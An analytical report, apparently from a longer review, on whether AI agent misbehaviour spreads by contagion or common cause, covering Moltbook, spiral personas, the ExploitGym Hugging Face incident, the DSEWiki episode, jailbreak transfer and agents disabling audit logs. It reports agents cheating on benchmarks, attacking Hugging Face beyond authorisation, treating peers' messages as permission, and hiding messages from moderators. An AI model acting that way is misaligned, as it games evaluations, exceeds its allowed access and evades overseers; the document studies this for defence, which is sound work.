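They also searched about 700,000 real Moltbook posts, written up to 18 March 2026, and found about 2,000 attempts to start something like a mind virus. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts wrote most of the related posts. The most prominent attempt was an invitation to post in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in future posts. Seven accounts wrote most of these invitations, and their posting was so closely coordinated that one person probably ran them all. A few other agents did as the invitation asked, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. Several agents were really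 infected, but there was no sign that any of them had infected another. Crustafarianism was a partial exception, since independent posts about it continued for a little while after the main account slowed down, though people who had read about it may have written some of them.

This search was better at finding copied text than ideas that had changed. It began with keywords for explicit attempts to spread something, then looked for posts with the same links or phrases or a similar overall meaning. It could easily have missed an idea that changed as much as the American-dominance payload did.

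*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined who started six viral trends on Moltbook. Agents on the site normally activate on a schedule, so regular posting suggests that an agent is acting alone, and irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Three of the trends came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts with too few posts to classify. None came from a clearly autonomous agent. However, irregular timing is only rough evidence of human prompting, since it correlated only weakly (0.17) with signs of human influence in what the accounts wrote.

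Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, and that human influence faded quickly along chains of replies, halving every 0.65 replies, which would leave about 12% after two. This fading matches the dilution on the replica, but Li had few long chains to measure because 94% of comments replied directly to a post. On Moltbook, trends that looked like contagion among agents more often came from a few operators posting a great deal.

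### Spiral personas

The largest supposed outbreak of this kind involved people as well as models. In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found that these chatbots had taken on remarkably similar characters. She called them "spiral personas" because they were preoccupied with spirals as a symbol of consciousness and unity. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports her estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 but notes that the number is uncertain.

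In a typical case, long conversations with ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o, led a user to believe that a conscious being had emerged. The user began posting manifestos the chatbot had written, and the two often then started a project together, such as an online community or a campaign for AI rights. Some users shared short prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez calls these "seeds", although in epidemic terms they are payloads. Others made "spores", longer files that could restore a particular persona. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes people using spores to move a persona to another model.

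In Lopez's account, the persona is the parasite and the model is the environment it lives in. She considers a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, and by harm she mainly means reinforcing false beliefs. She thinks most cases met this description, but that many were fairly benign and outright psychosis was the exception.

Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that a persona is more like a symptom than the parasite itself, and that a pattern of information, which can live in both models and people, is what reproduces. If so, a persona's sincerity is little evidence of whether it is safe. A pattern could spread precisely because the personas it produces really do seem kind or distressed, which makes people want to help them.

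One commenter on Lopez's post suggested comparing starter prompts to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion carries very little information, because the normal protein already has the potential to take on the harmful shape. Similarly, a prompt might only trigger a character that the model could already play. TechRepublic reports a finding that supports this view. Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, before spiral personas became common, so it can't have learned the character from spiralist posts.

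If the prion comparison is right, personas should vary more with the model than with the prompt. One could test this by giving the same ten starter prompts to each of ten models and asking judges to group the resulting personas without knowing which prompt or model produced them. If the judges grouped them mainly by prompt, the prompts would be passing on something specific, and the comparison with a virus would be stronger.

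The blogger nostalgebraist made a different objection in the comments on Lopez's post. Users who believe they have met a suffering, conscious being have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and an account that treats their posts as symptoms leaves out that reason. It would be like describing Christianity as a text that makes its hosts construct large buildings, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that patterns of spread are worth studying whether or not the claims are true. That is fair, but anyone who wants to predict which of two personas will spread still has to know why people find one more convincing, a question that doesn't arise with a virus.

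Other critics doubted that anything was evolving. A commenter on Douglas's post pointed out that training shapes a model's behaviour directly, and that copying a model's weights introduces no errors for natural selection to act on. Another suggested that GPT-4o had simply learned to produce vaguely spiritual talk because it pleases certain users. On that view, the personas resembled each other because many users were talking to the same model.

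Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. A common cause, such as the update, would produce a sudden rise, but rapid contagion could too. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published insights they had thought were their own, which suggests that the ideas arose independently. But in the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a prompt from somebody else. Some cases were probably contagious and others not, but the proportions are unknown.

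### How the predictions fared

To his credit, Douglas makes predictions that could turn out wrong. They rest on a standard idea in parasitology, that how a parasite spreads affects how much harm it does. A parasite that needs lasting contact with a working host does badly if it disables that host, but one that spreads through contaminated water can still spread after doing so. Personas that depend on a long relationship with one user should therefore become milder, while those that spread through training data or from one AI to another could be more harmful. He named late 2026 as the time to check his prediction about distinct strains.

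| Prediction | What would count against it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strains develop for different routes of transmission | Personas remain uniform or use many routes at once | Little sign of distinct strains, but also fewer cases in which they could develop |
| Traits that help transmission persist, while symbols change | Symbols last as long as the useful traits | Calls for AI rights and for spreading the message persist, but so does the spiral |
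| Attempts at suppression produce personas that evade them | Suppression works and no new forms appear | No clear test |
| Cases become either very mild or very harmful | Moderately harmful cases remain common | No measurements of harm over time |

The evidence is mostly against specialised strains. In August 2026 TechRepublic was still describing a single broad type, although much of its material dated from 2025. It cites CivAI's finding that about 30% of the personas CivAI tracked had organised some kind of project, including communities, manifestos and efforts to preserve the persona. That sounds more like one type spreading by several routes than like specialised strains. But the prediction of strains has not clearly failed, because Douglas had warned that they might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, and it shrank.

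Personas on different models keep returning to continuity and AI rights, which matches Douglas's prediction about lasting traits. But the models that wrote payloads for Papadopoulos and colleagues also returned to consciousness and persistence, without any selection for transmission. If models already lean towards these themes, finding them in many personas does not show that they helped the personas spread.

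OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 was the most revealing test, though an unplanned one. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model each day, according to Fortune (2026). Spiralist posts fell sharply afterwards, TechRepublic reports, citing The Verge. If the personas had been spreading well between models, withdrawing one little-used model should not have had such a large effect. But about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject, and newer models could still produce such personas under some conditions.

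This is roughly what one would expect if GPT-4o started most cases and other models could keep them going. In epidemic terms, existing cases recover slowly but cause few new ones. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that new cases may be rare because many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement, so hardly anyone read the posts that could have spread the persona.

The number of posts is a poor measure of the number of cases, because one devoted user can write hundreds and many affected users write none. Withdrawing GPT-4o was also a poor test of whether personas evolve to evade suppression, because it removed the model in which most cases began and so put little pressure on personas elsewhere to disguise themselves.

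Researchers lack information about how individual cases began. Lopez found no direct reports of an awakening on another company's model from users who had not already been using ChatGPT, and very few cases in which ChatGPT seemed to play no part. Researchers could survey affected users about which model they were using when the persona first appeared and what spiralist material they had already seen. If most had seen none, the personas' shared character probably came from the model. If most had first tried someone else's prompt, researchers could begin to trace who had passed what to whom.

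## Is it contagion when many agents misbehave in the same way?

When many people fall ill at once, epidemiologists first try to find out whether the patients are infecting each other. If they are, as with measles in a school, it is a propagated outbreak. If they all fell ill from the same source, such as fish served at a wedding, it is a common-source outbreak. Some outbreaks are mixed, for instance if the wedding guests then infect their families.

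The timing of cases often helps distinguish a shared cause from contagion. Guests who ate the same bad meal fall ill within about one incubation period, whereas an illness that passes between people tends to produce waves about one incubation period apart. Timing is less useful for AI agents, because an agent may act on a message within seconds or return to it days later.

Engineers have a similar concept, common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because of something they share. Suppose a building has two pumps, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps are out 0.01% of the time. If one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a flood that disables both, they are both out about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. Copies of a model share far more than two pumps do, and even different models can fail alike. *Trading Agents or Market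 Crashers?* cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

### A reproduction number with no transmission

Suppose a company gives a task to 1,000 agents in the first hour, 3,000 new agents in the second and 9,000 in the third. The agents can't communicate, and 1% of each group find and use the same prohibited shortcut within an hour of starting. The company sees 10 cases, then 30, then 90. An analyst who assumes that each hour's cases caused the next hour's will estimate that R = 3, when it is zero. Isolating every affected agent would not prevent any new cases, and if the rollout kept tripling, the fourth hour would bring 270.

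Cases make up 1% of the new agents every hour, which fits both a common cause and transmission. If each case caused three more among the next hour's agents, the share would stay at 1% because the number of new agents also triples. The company has to change the rollout to find out which explanation is right. If it starts only 9,000 agents in the fourth hour, there should be 90 new cases if they have a common cause, and 270 if they spread by transmission with R = 3.

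Contagion is even harder to identify when it causes only some of the cases. Suppose that 1% of new agents find the shortcut unaided and that each case also causes one more in the following hour, so R = 1. The hourly counts of new cases are now 10, 40, 130 and 400. The ratio between successive counts falls from 4 to 3.25 to 3.08 and keeps approaching 3. It approaches 3 for any R below 3, because the rollout's growth rate eventually determines how fast cases grow. In this example, a third of new cases eventually come from other agents, but the growth rate is almost the same as if none did.

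### Why observation alone is not enough

In 1993, the economist Charles Manski called a general version of this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell whether a person was moving their reflection or the reflection was moving the person. It can be similarly hard to tell whether members of a group behave alike because they respond to each other's behaviour, because they respond to what the other members are like, or because they are similar people in similar surroundings.

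A simple equation shows the problem. Let m be the share of agents that misbehave, b the share that would do so unaided, and w the strength of their influence on one another. Then

m = b + wm

m = b / (1 − w)

If 20% of agents misbehave, all of them might have done so without influencing each other, or 10% might have misbehaved on their own and led another 10% to do the same. Observations of this group would fit both explanations, no matter how many we made.

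The company could distinguish the two explanations by making the shortcut unavailable to a randomly chosen half of the agents. If the agents don't influence each other, 20% of the other half will still misbehave. With w = 0.5, that rate falls to about 13% because they see less misconduct.

Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas extended the problem to social networks in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011). If you jump off a bridge after your friend does, your friend may have inspired you, you may have become friends because you both like jumping off bridges, or the bridge may be collapsing. Knowing who jumped first doesn't help much in telling these explanations apart. If an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, a friend's past behaviour will predict yours even without influence, because it is evidence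 about the trait you share. Researchers can adjust for such traits only if they have measured the ones that matter.

For agents, an impossible task can act as the unmeasured trait. An agent that can't solve its task is more likely to cheat, and it is also more likely to explore the system it runs on, where it may find messages from other agents. Agents that read the messages will then cheat more often than agents that don't, even if the messages have no effect.

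### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep its tens of thousands of agents apart, but they all used Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there for others to find.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the benchmark scored them so that they could cheat.

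Much of this had a common cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 (22%) of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, the unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that came up on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on the same unreleased research model. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were more likely to end up on the board.

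The board's own history points the same way. Agents had been using Artifactory to exchange messages since May, and OpenAI erased those messages when it rebuilt the server in early July. By 8 July agents had set up two new boards in different ways, about five hours apart, and the founder of the more popular one didn't know about the other. If the habit had lived only in the messages, erasing them should have ended it. The same server, similar tasks and the same model were enough to bring it back. (OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier board existed, so the habit may also have passed through training.)

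As in the worked example, the number of agents on the board is a poor guide to transmission, because many more agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. The later decline is also a poor guide, because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. Someone fitting an SIR curve could easily have mistaken this for recovery.

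### What shows that the agents influenced each other

Wijk and colleagues had more direct evidence than most observers of an outbreak, because they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, and matched many of the important messages to agents that had read them.

The transcripts made it possible to distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, a folder where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one because it too was struggling with the number of messages, apparently without having seen the first. Later still, an agent looked at someone else's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. The transcripts suggest at least two inventions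 with a common cause, followed by copying. With only the dates, one would probably have inferred a single chain of transmission through all of these agents.

The agents could be wrong about whether a behavior had spread between them. The founder of the main board apparently thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, but its own messages had prompted them.

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of influence. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it on the board. The share of agents taking part then rose quickly from about 20%. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. Their tasks had been just as hard the day before, so the tasks alone can't explain why so many changed course within hours of the discovery.

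Some agents also changed their minds after hearing from others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because this was outside its task. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this message as authorisation. Agents sometimes restrained one another too. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering. A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

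This is good evidence that agents influenced each other, but weaker evidence of an epidemic. A post on a board that everyone reads can affect hundreds of agents directly, so the outbreak may be more like one caused by a contaminated well than a chain of infections, although here the source of the contamination was itself an agent. There was some onward transmission, since agents reproduced methods, posted improvements and passed on assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinator. But nobody has counted how many other agents each participant led to take part.

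It is also unclear how much of the motive came from other agents. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. So most seem to have joined because the attack now looked useful for something they already wanted. If so, other agents influenced how they pursued that goal but didn't give them the goal.

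These numbers are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. A bigger limitation is that their transcripts came only from agents that had used the board. Estimating the board's overall effect would require comparing these agents with others that had equally difficult tasks and equally large budgets but never found the board.

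It is fairly clear how agents converged on this board. They used the same server and could see traces of each other's activity there. They also began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list that other agents saw. We therefore don't need the hidden channel that Wu and colleagues considered to explain the convergence on the main board.

### How did agents find DSEWiki?

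DSEWiki is a much more puzzling case. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), this German wiki for software developers had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents left roughly 17,000 posts there. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted using 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. The agents shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI said on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards, Satter reported for Reuters. According to Fortune (2026), the company called the episode an instance of misalignment but did not say when it had learned of it.

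The agents clearly communicated with each other. They first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026), which cites the researchers who found the posts. Activity rose sharply in June, when agents began addressing each other and pooling answers. On 19 June, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, and one told the others where to look if a page disappeared.

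But a wiki's edit history doesn't show what agents read. An agent could have copied an answer without leaving a trace, or posted one without reading anybody else's. The 3,700 names may not correspond to 3,700 agents, since an agent can use several names and several agents can choose the same one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents were working on such tasks each week, so even an accurate count of new participants would not give a reproduction number. Activity stopped on 22 June, which Willison attributes to OpenAI shutting the agents down, so the end of the outbreak doesn't show how the behavior spread either.

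The main open question is why the agents chose this wiki out of the whole web. Wu and colleagues' explanations all remain possible, but the dates rule out one version of the hidden-channel explanation. OpenAI dates the first message on Artifactory to 12 May, a day after agents first tried to edit the wikis, so messages there can't have prompted the first attempts, though they could still have led later agents to DSEWiki.

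OpenAI could probably resolve much of this by checking its own transcripts to see whether each agent first got the wiki's address from the task, a search result or another agent's message. If most agents found the address through a search, the convergence was mainly a common-source event, even though the agents influenced each other after they arrived.

### Jailbreaks that work on several models

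The same jailbreak text can work on two models without anything passing between them, because both may have the same weakness. Similarly, one key can open twenty houses if their locks share a flaw. People sometimes say that such a jailbreak "spreads" from one model to another, but the word implies a transmission that need not have happened.

Andy Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks developed on freely downloadable models could also work on commercial ones. Rico Angell and colleagues found in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) that jailbreaks transferred better between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. When they made one model more like another by training it on the other's harmless answers, transfer increased. Because this experiment changed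 the suspected common cause directly, it is much better evidence for that cause than a list of models that fail alike.

Newer models still share weaknesses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites successful prompt injections against GPT-5-class, Claude 4.x and Gemini 3.x models. In its own tests, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all sold an entire shareholding after reading one fake headline. The models did not need to influence one another to make the same mistake.

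Jailbreaks do pass from person to person. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts that had kept improving such prompts for more than 100 days, and that people were increasingly sharing them on websites that collect prompts. These prompts are a tool that spreads among attackers, so the "hosts" are the people who know a prompt, not the models they use it on.

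The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a suitable model in 1969, for new consumer products. If A is the share of potential users who have adopted the product, then

dA/dt = (p + qA)(1 − A)

where p is the rate at which people adopt it because of outside sources, such as advertising, and q measures the effect of earlier adopters. If p is zero, this is the logistic equation that fitted Code Red. If q is zero, everybody learns of the prompt from a common source, such as a popular website. Researchers who see only the early part of the curve often can't estimate p and q separately, so a rapid rise in the use of a jailbreak does not show that users are recruiting each other.

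The distinction also matters for defence. Removing a popular post only slows the prompt's spread among people, but a developer that fixes the weakness makes the prompt useless at once to everyone who knows it, without having to trace them.

### Spread through a market price

Agents can also affect each other without sharing messages or a harmful instruction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market in which several hundred AI agents traded the same stock. In one experiment, 400 agents read a fake headline and sold everything within the same decision cycle, and the market crashed in every run. The headline reached each agent directly, so this was a common-source outbreak.

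Another experiment had no attacker and no false information. It began with a simulated crash the size of the one that hit the US stock market in May 2010, with the price falling by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents running on a model that tended to sell when prices fell increased the drop to 17.3%. Each sale lowered the price, which led other agents to sell. Each agent read a correct price and made the kind of decision it would have made alone.

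A rough calculation shows how this resembles an epidemic. Suppose that every percentage point of decline leads to enough selling to cause a further f points. The total decline is then the initial decline divided by 1 − f, and the two results imply that f is about 0.47. This is a little like a reproduction number below 1, since each round of selling is smaller than the last, but the rounds still add up to nearly double the original crash. (The simulated agents needn't respond in equal steps, so 0.47 is only an illustration.)

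The resemblance to contagion does not extend to individual cases. All the agents' sales move the same price, and all the agents read it, so it is impossible to tell which seller affected which. There is also no payload to look for. In the simulation, an automatic freeze on orders and strict loss limits, both outside the language model, removed the extra damage. The exchange-style trading pause tested against the fake headline did not start in any of 300 runs.

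Something similar happened on OpenAI's server on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Even an agent that had never read the message board could lose access to its software packages because of the others' activity.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response when somebody changes one part of the system and leaves the rest alone:

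| Change | Influence through messages | Common cause | Effects through a shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block messages within randomly chosen groups of agents | Fewer cases in those groups | No change | No change |
| Remove the suspected common cause, then plant one case | The planted case can still spread | No further cases | The planted case can still affect others |
| Give each group its own server or market, but keep messages | Little change | No change | Groups stop affecting each other |

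Random assignment matters in the first of these experiments. If a company closes a channel only after noticing a problem, the agents that lose access will already differ from the others. The company should also assign whole groups rather than single agents, because cutting off one agent may change what the others in its group read.

Testing whole groups requires more agents than testing independent ones, because agents in the same group tend to behave alike. If ρ is the correlation between two members' behaviour, a group of n agents provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With 20 groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 agents provide only about as much information as 170 independent ones. Common causes can therefore make an experiment less informative, as well as mislead an observer.

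An experiment that takes less compute reuses existing conversations. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) removed selected messages from an agent's context and asked it to decide again. In conversations with planted messages, the agent originally broke a rule in 93% of cases. Removing the messages that the method had identified as responsible lowered this to 6%, while removing the same number at random left it at 88%. The random removals control for the possibility that a shorter conversation might change an agent's decision regardless of what the missing messages said.

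This shows that particular messages can cause a violation, but not how often they do so in general. Chidichimo included only harmful conversations in which the messages had made the prohibited action more attractive to the model. This selection largely excluded violations that would have happened anyway.

Another of Chidichimo's tests shows why it can be a mistake to treat contagion and a shared cause as alternatives. Agents preparing a software release wrote their own messages and were required to keep audit logging on. They turned it off in 13% of decisions under neutral conditions and in 40% when they had a shared incentive to do so. The method also traced 96% of the violations to messages in the conversation, and in about three quarters of those it could analyse, the responsible messages included one from another agent. Removing either the incentive or the messages would probably have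 prevented many of the same violations, so the shares attributed to each could add up to more than 100%.

The obvious experiment for the Hugging Face incident would be to restart the same agents on the same tasks, some with the board and some without. OpenAI has since tested one condition the agents shared, the instructions and software around the model. With those used in the public version of ChatGPT, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Varying access to the board as well would show how much the messages added. But OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, and the others might respond to the board differently.

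## Do messages influence an agent one at a time or in combination?

When Chidichimo removed messages from agents' conversations and the violations stopped, that showed that messages can cause misconduct, but not how the effects of several messages add up. The epidemic equations assume that each exposure acts independently. If one message has a 20% chance of changing an agent's behaviour, three messages have a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. An agent might instead follow a quite different rule and change only after hearing from three sources:

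| Messages, each from a different agent | Chance of change if exposures are independent | Chance of change if three sources are required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 59% | 100% |

The agents in the last column would appear perfectly safe in a test that showed them one message at a time, even though three colleagues together could change their behaviour every time.

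### Simple and complex contagion

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) calls a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough to spread it, and complex if a person needs contact with two or more. The distinction depends on the number of sources rather than the number of exposures. A cold is a simple contagion even though it may take several exposures to catch, because they can all come from the same child. A hundred messages from one agent also count as only one source, so they would not be enough to spread a complex contagion.

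People may need several sources before they adopt a belief or behaviour, because an action is worthwhile only if others join in, because a claim becomes more credible or a behaviour more legitimate when more people support it, or because emotions intensify in a crowd. Some of these reasons could apply to AI agents too. An agent might doubt one colleague's report that a safety check no longer applies, but believe it once two others confirm it.

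R0 is nearly useless for complex contagion. If an agent misbehaves only after exposure to three misbehaving sources, one case can never cause another by itself, so R0 is always zero. Yet misbehavior can still spread to nearly every agent if enough of them misbehave at the start. Suppose that in each round every agent reads messages from ten others, chosen at random, and misbehaves in the next round only if at least three of the ten are misbehaving now. If 10% of agents misbehave at the start, about 7% do so in the next round and 3% in the one after. If 15% misbehave at the start, the share rises to 18%, then 26%, and soon nearly all of them misbehave. The tipping point, which researchers call a critical mass, is about 13%. A company that had only seen small outbreaks die out would have no warning of it.

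### Which links should a defender cut?

In a ring where each agent exchanges messages with the two nearest agents on each side, a simple contagion, which needs only one source, spreads step by step, and a single extra link across the middle lets it jump to the far side. If agents need two sources, that link can't spread the contagion, because the agent at the far end hears from only one. Centola and Macy calculated that a contagion requiring *a* sources needs a bridge of a(a + 1)/2 links to pass between neighbourhoods on a ring. A contagion requiring two sources therefore needs three links, two to convert one agent and a third to help convert the next.

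Which links are worth cutting depends on the type of contagion. Three links cross any given point on this ring. A defender has to cut all three to stop a simple contagion there, but cutting any one of them stops a complex contagion that needs two sources. A company should therefore watch the rare links between distant departments to limit simple contagion. Members of neighbouring teams hear the same thing from several colleagues, so the company should reduce the overlap between those teams to limit complex contagion.

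Some measures that protect against one kind of contagion make the other worse. When Centola and Macy replaced local links with random ones in simulations, simple contagions spread faster. Complex contagions didn't speed up at first, sometimes sped up as more links were replaced, and eventually stopped spreading. A company that regularly reshuffles its teams of agents could therefore protect itself against complex contagion while speeding up simple contagion.

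But the advice about long links depends on agents following the rule strictly. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long links also speed up complex contagion if people occasionally adopt after fewer exposures than they normally need. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that normally needs three sources will probably act on just one at times. A defender who doesn't know how agents respond to repeated messages should guard the long links too.

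### How messages combine in one decision

Chidichimo's method, Collective Dependence Analysis, measures how strongly a model favours a prohibited action over a permitted one when it reads different subsets of a conversation. Let h(S) be this support when the model reads only the set of messages S, along with its usual instructions. It is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit doubles the odds of the prohibited action, and the method limits it to between 0 and 4. If M is the full set of messages and ∅ is none at all, then for any message i

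necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(∅)

Suppose one message says that audit logs go to a certain server, and another says that this server is down for maintenance. If an agent turns logging off only after reading both, each message is necessary and neither is sufficient. If two messages each give the agent a good enough reason to turn logging off, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The method distinguishes four main patterns:

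| Pattern | What supports the action | Smallest removal that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Single | A | A |
| Redundant | A or B | Both A and B |
| Joint | A and B together | Either A or B |
| Mixed | A together with B or C | A |

Chidichimo first tested the method on 2,520 conversations of 10 to 50 messages, with supporting messages planted in known patterns. In the 1,670 conversations that qualified for analysis, removing only the most necessary message lowered violations from 93% to 45%, while removing every message the method selected lowered them to 6%.

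That 45% is an average over the patterns Chidichimo chose to plant, so it does not show how well removing a single message would work in general. Across all the planted conversations, including those that didn't qualify, removing one of three redundant messages left violations at 99%. When two messages were jointly required, removing one lowered violations from 43% to 7%.

The patterns in unplanted conversations are therefore more informative. Of the 485 qualifying violations in the simulated software release, 61% were redundant, 17% depended on a single message, 17% were mixed and 5% were joint.

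Redundancy is compatible with ordinary infection. If each of three messages has an 80% chance of causing a violation, all three together cause one 99% of the time, and any two still do so 96% of the time. Removing one message barely helps, even though each acts independently. The single-message cases fit ordinary infection too, so an epidemic model could in principle describe 78% of the violations. (Redundancy doesn't prove that messages act independently, though, because when violations are already near 100% there is little room to see what another message adds.)

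An ordinary infection model cannot represent joint support. Neither half of the information about the server is a payload, because an agent that reads only one half does nothing wrong. Measuring the adoption probability of each message separately would give zero both times, and a filter that checked messages one at a time might pass both. Many mixed cases also need a combination of messages, so the share of cases that the model cannot represent may be as high as 22%.

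There is much less evidence about joint support than about redundancy. Only 24 of the 485 unplanted violations were joint. Of the planted conversations that required three messages together, 83% failed to qualify because the messages did not make the model favour the prohibited action enough. On the two tasks that Chidichimo reserved for testing, only four such conversations remained, and the method did not identify all three messages in any of them.

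This is partly because Llama 3.3 70B, the model making the decisions, rarely put three facts together. It broke the rule in only 12% of runs when it had to combine three messages, compared with nearly 100% when any one of the three was enough. More capable models may combine facts more readily, so 5% may be too low for them.

Whether messages act in combination also depends on the setting. In a meeting-scheduling task, dishonest agents repeatedly claimed that a participant was travelling. Of the 220 false beliefs that qualified, 188 were redundant and none was joint, as expected when the same claim is repeated. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to identify hidden impostors, 34 of 130 mistaken votes (26%) were joint. That figure is uncertain because repeated analyses of the same votes agreed on the pattern only about half the time.

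Even when messages influence an agent in combination, the effect need not be a complex contagion. Chidichimo tested combinations of messages regardless of who sent them, so one colleague could supply both facts about the server. To test for complex contagion, researchers would have to vary the number of senders, keep the content of the messages the same, and plot how often agents act. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar earlier experiment, in which agents' beliefs followed an S-shaped, threshold-like curve as more of their neighbours disagreed with them. This looks more like complex contagion than independent exposures.

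One reason to expect such a curve is that an agent's context usually still contains the earlier messages when the next one arrives, so the agent reads them together. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a model that might suit such agents, in which individuals accumulate exposure over a window of recent contacts and adopt once their total exposure reaches a threshold. Adoption spreads like a disease if one contact is enough, and like a complex contagion if several are needed.

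### Critical mass in groups of language models

If agents respond to combinations of messages, whole groups may have tipping points. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) looked for them with the naming game, in which two randomly paired players each choose a name and score points if their choices match. The players were copies of one language model, usually 24. Each could see the results of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one name by about the fifteenth round.

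The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. When there were too few, the rest of the group kept its convention, but above a critical mass everyone switched. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people in which the critical mass was about 25%. Among the language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was already using. The group with the lowest figure had 48 members, so 2% was a single agent. In some Llama 3.1 groups, the convention collapsed without any of these added agents.

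No single adoption probability could describe the agents' individual choices. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played only one game, and failed to match its partner, switched to the partner's name about 97% of the time, as in a very infectious simple contagion. In an established group, every agent remembers five successful games with the same name and may need much more contrary evidence before it switches. The order of events also matters, which it would not if exposures were independent. Among agents that had played two games and seen each of two names once, the share choosing a particular name next was 55% or 85%, depending on which they had seen first.

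The critical mass needed to change a group's convention depends on the conventions involved as well as the group, just as R0 depends on the population as well as the pathogen. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used names for emotions as the competing conventions. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the group could move it from one name to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Sometimes a smaller minority could succeed by first moving the group to a third name, though fewer than 10% of two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. A company that tested its agents' resistance only to direct pressure could miss these shortcuts.

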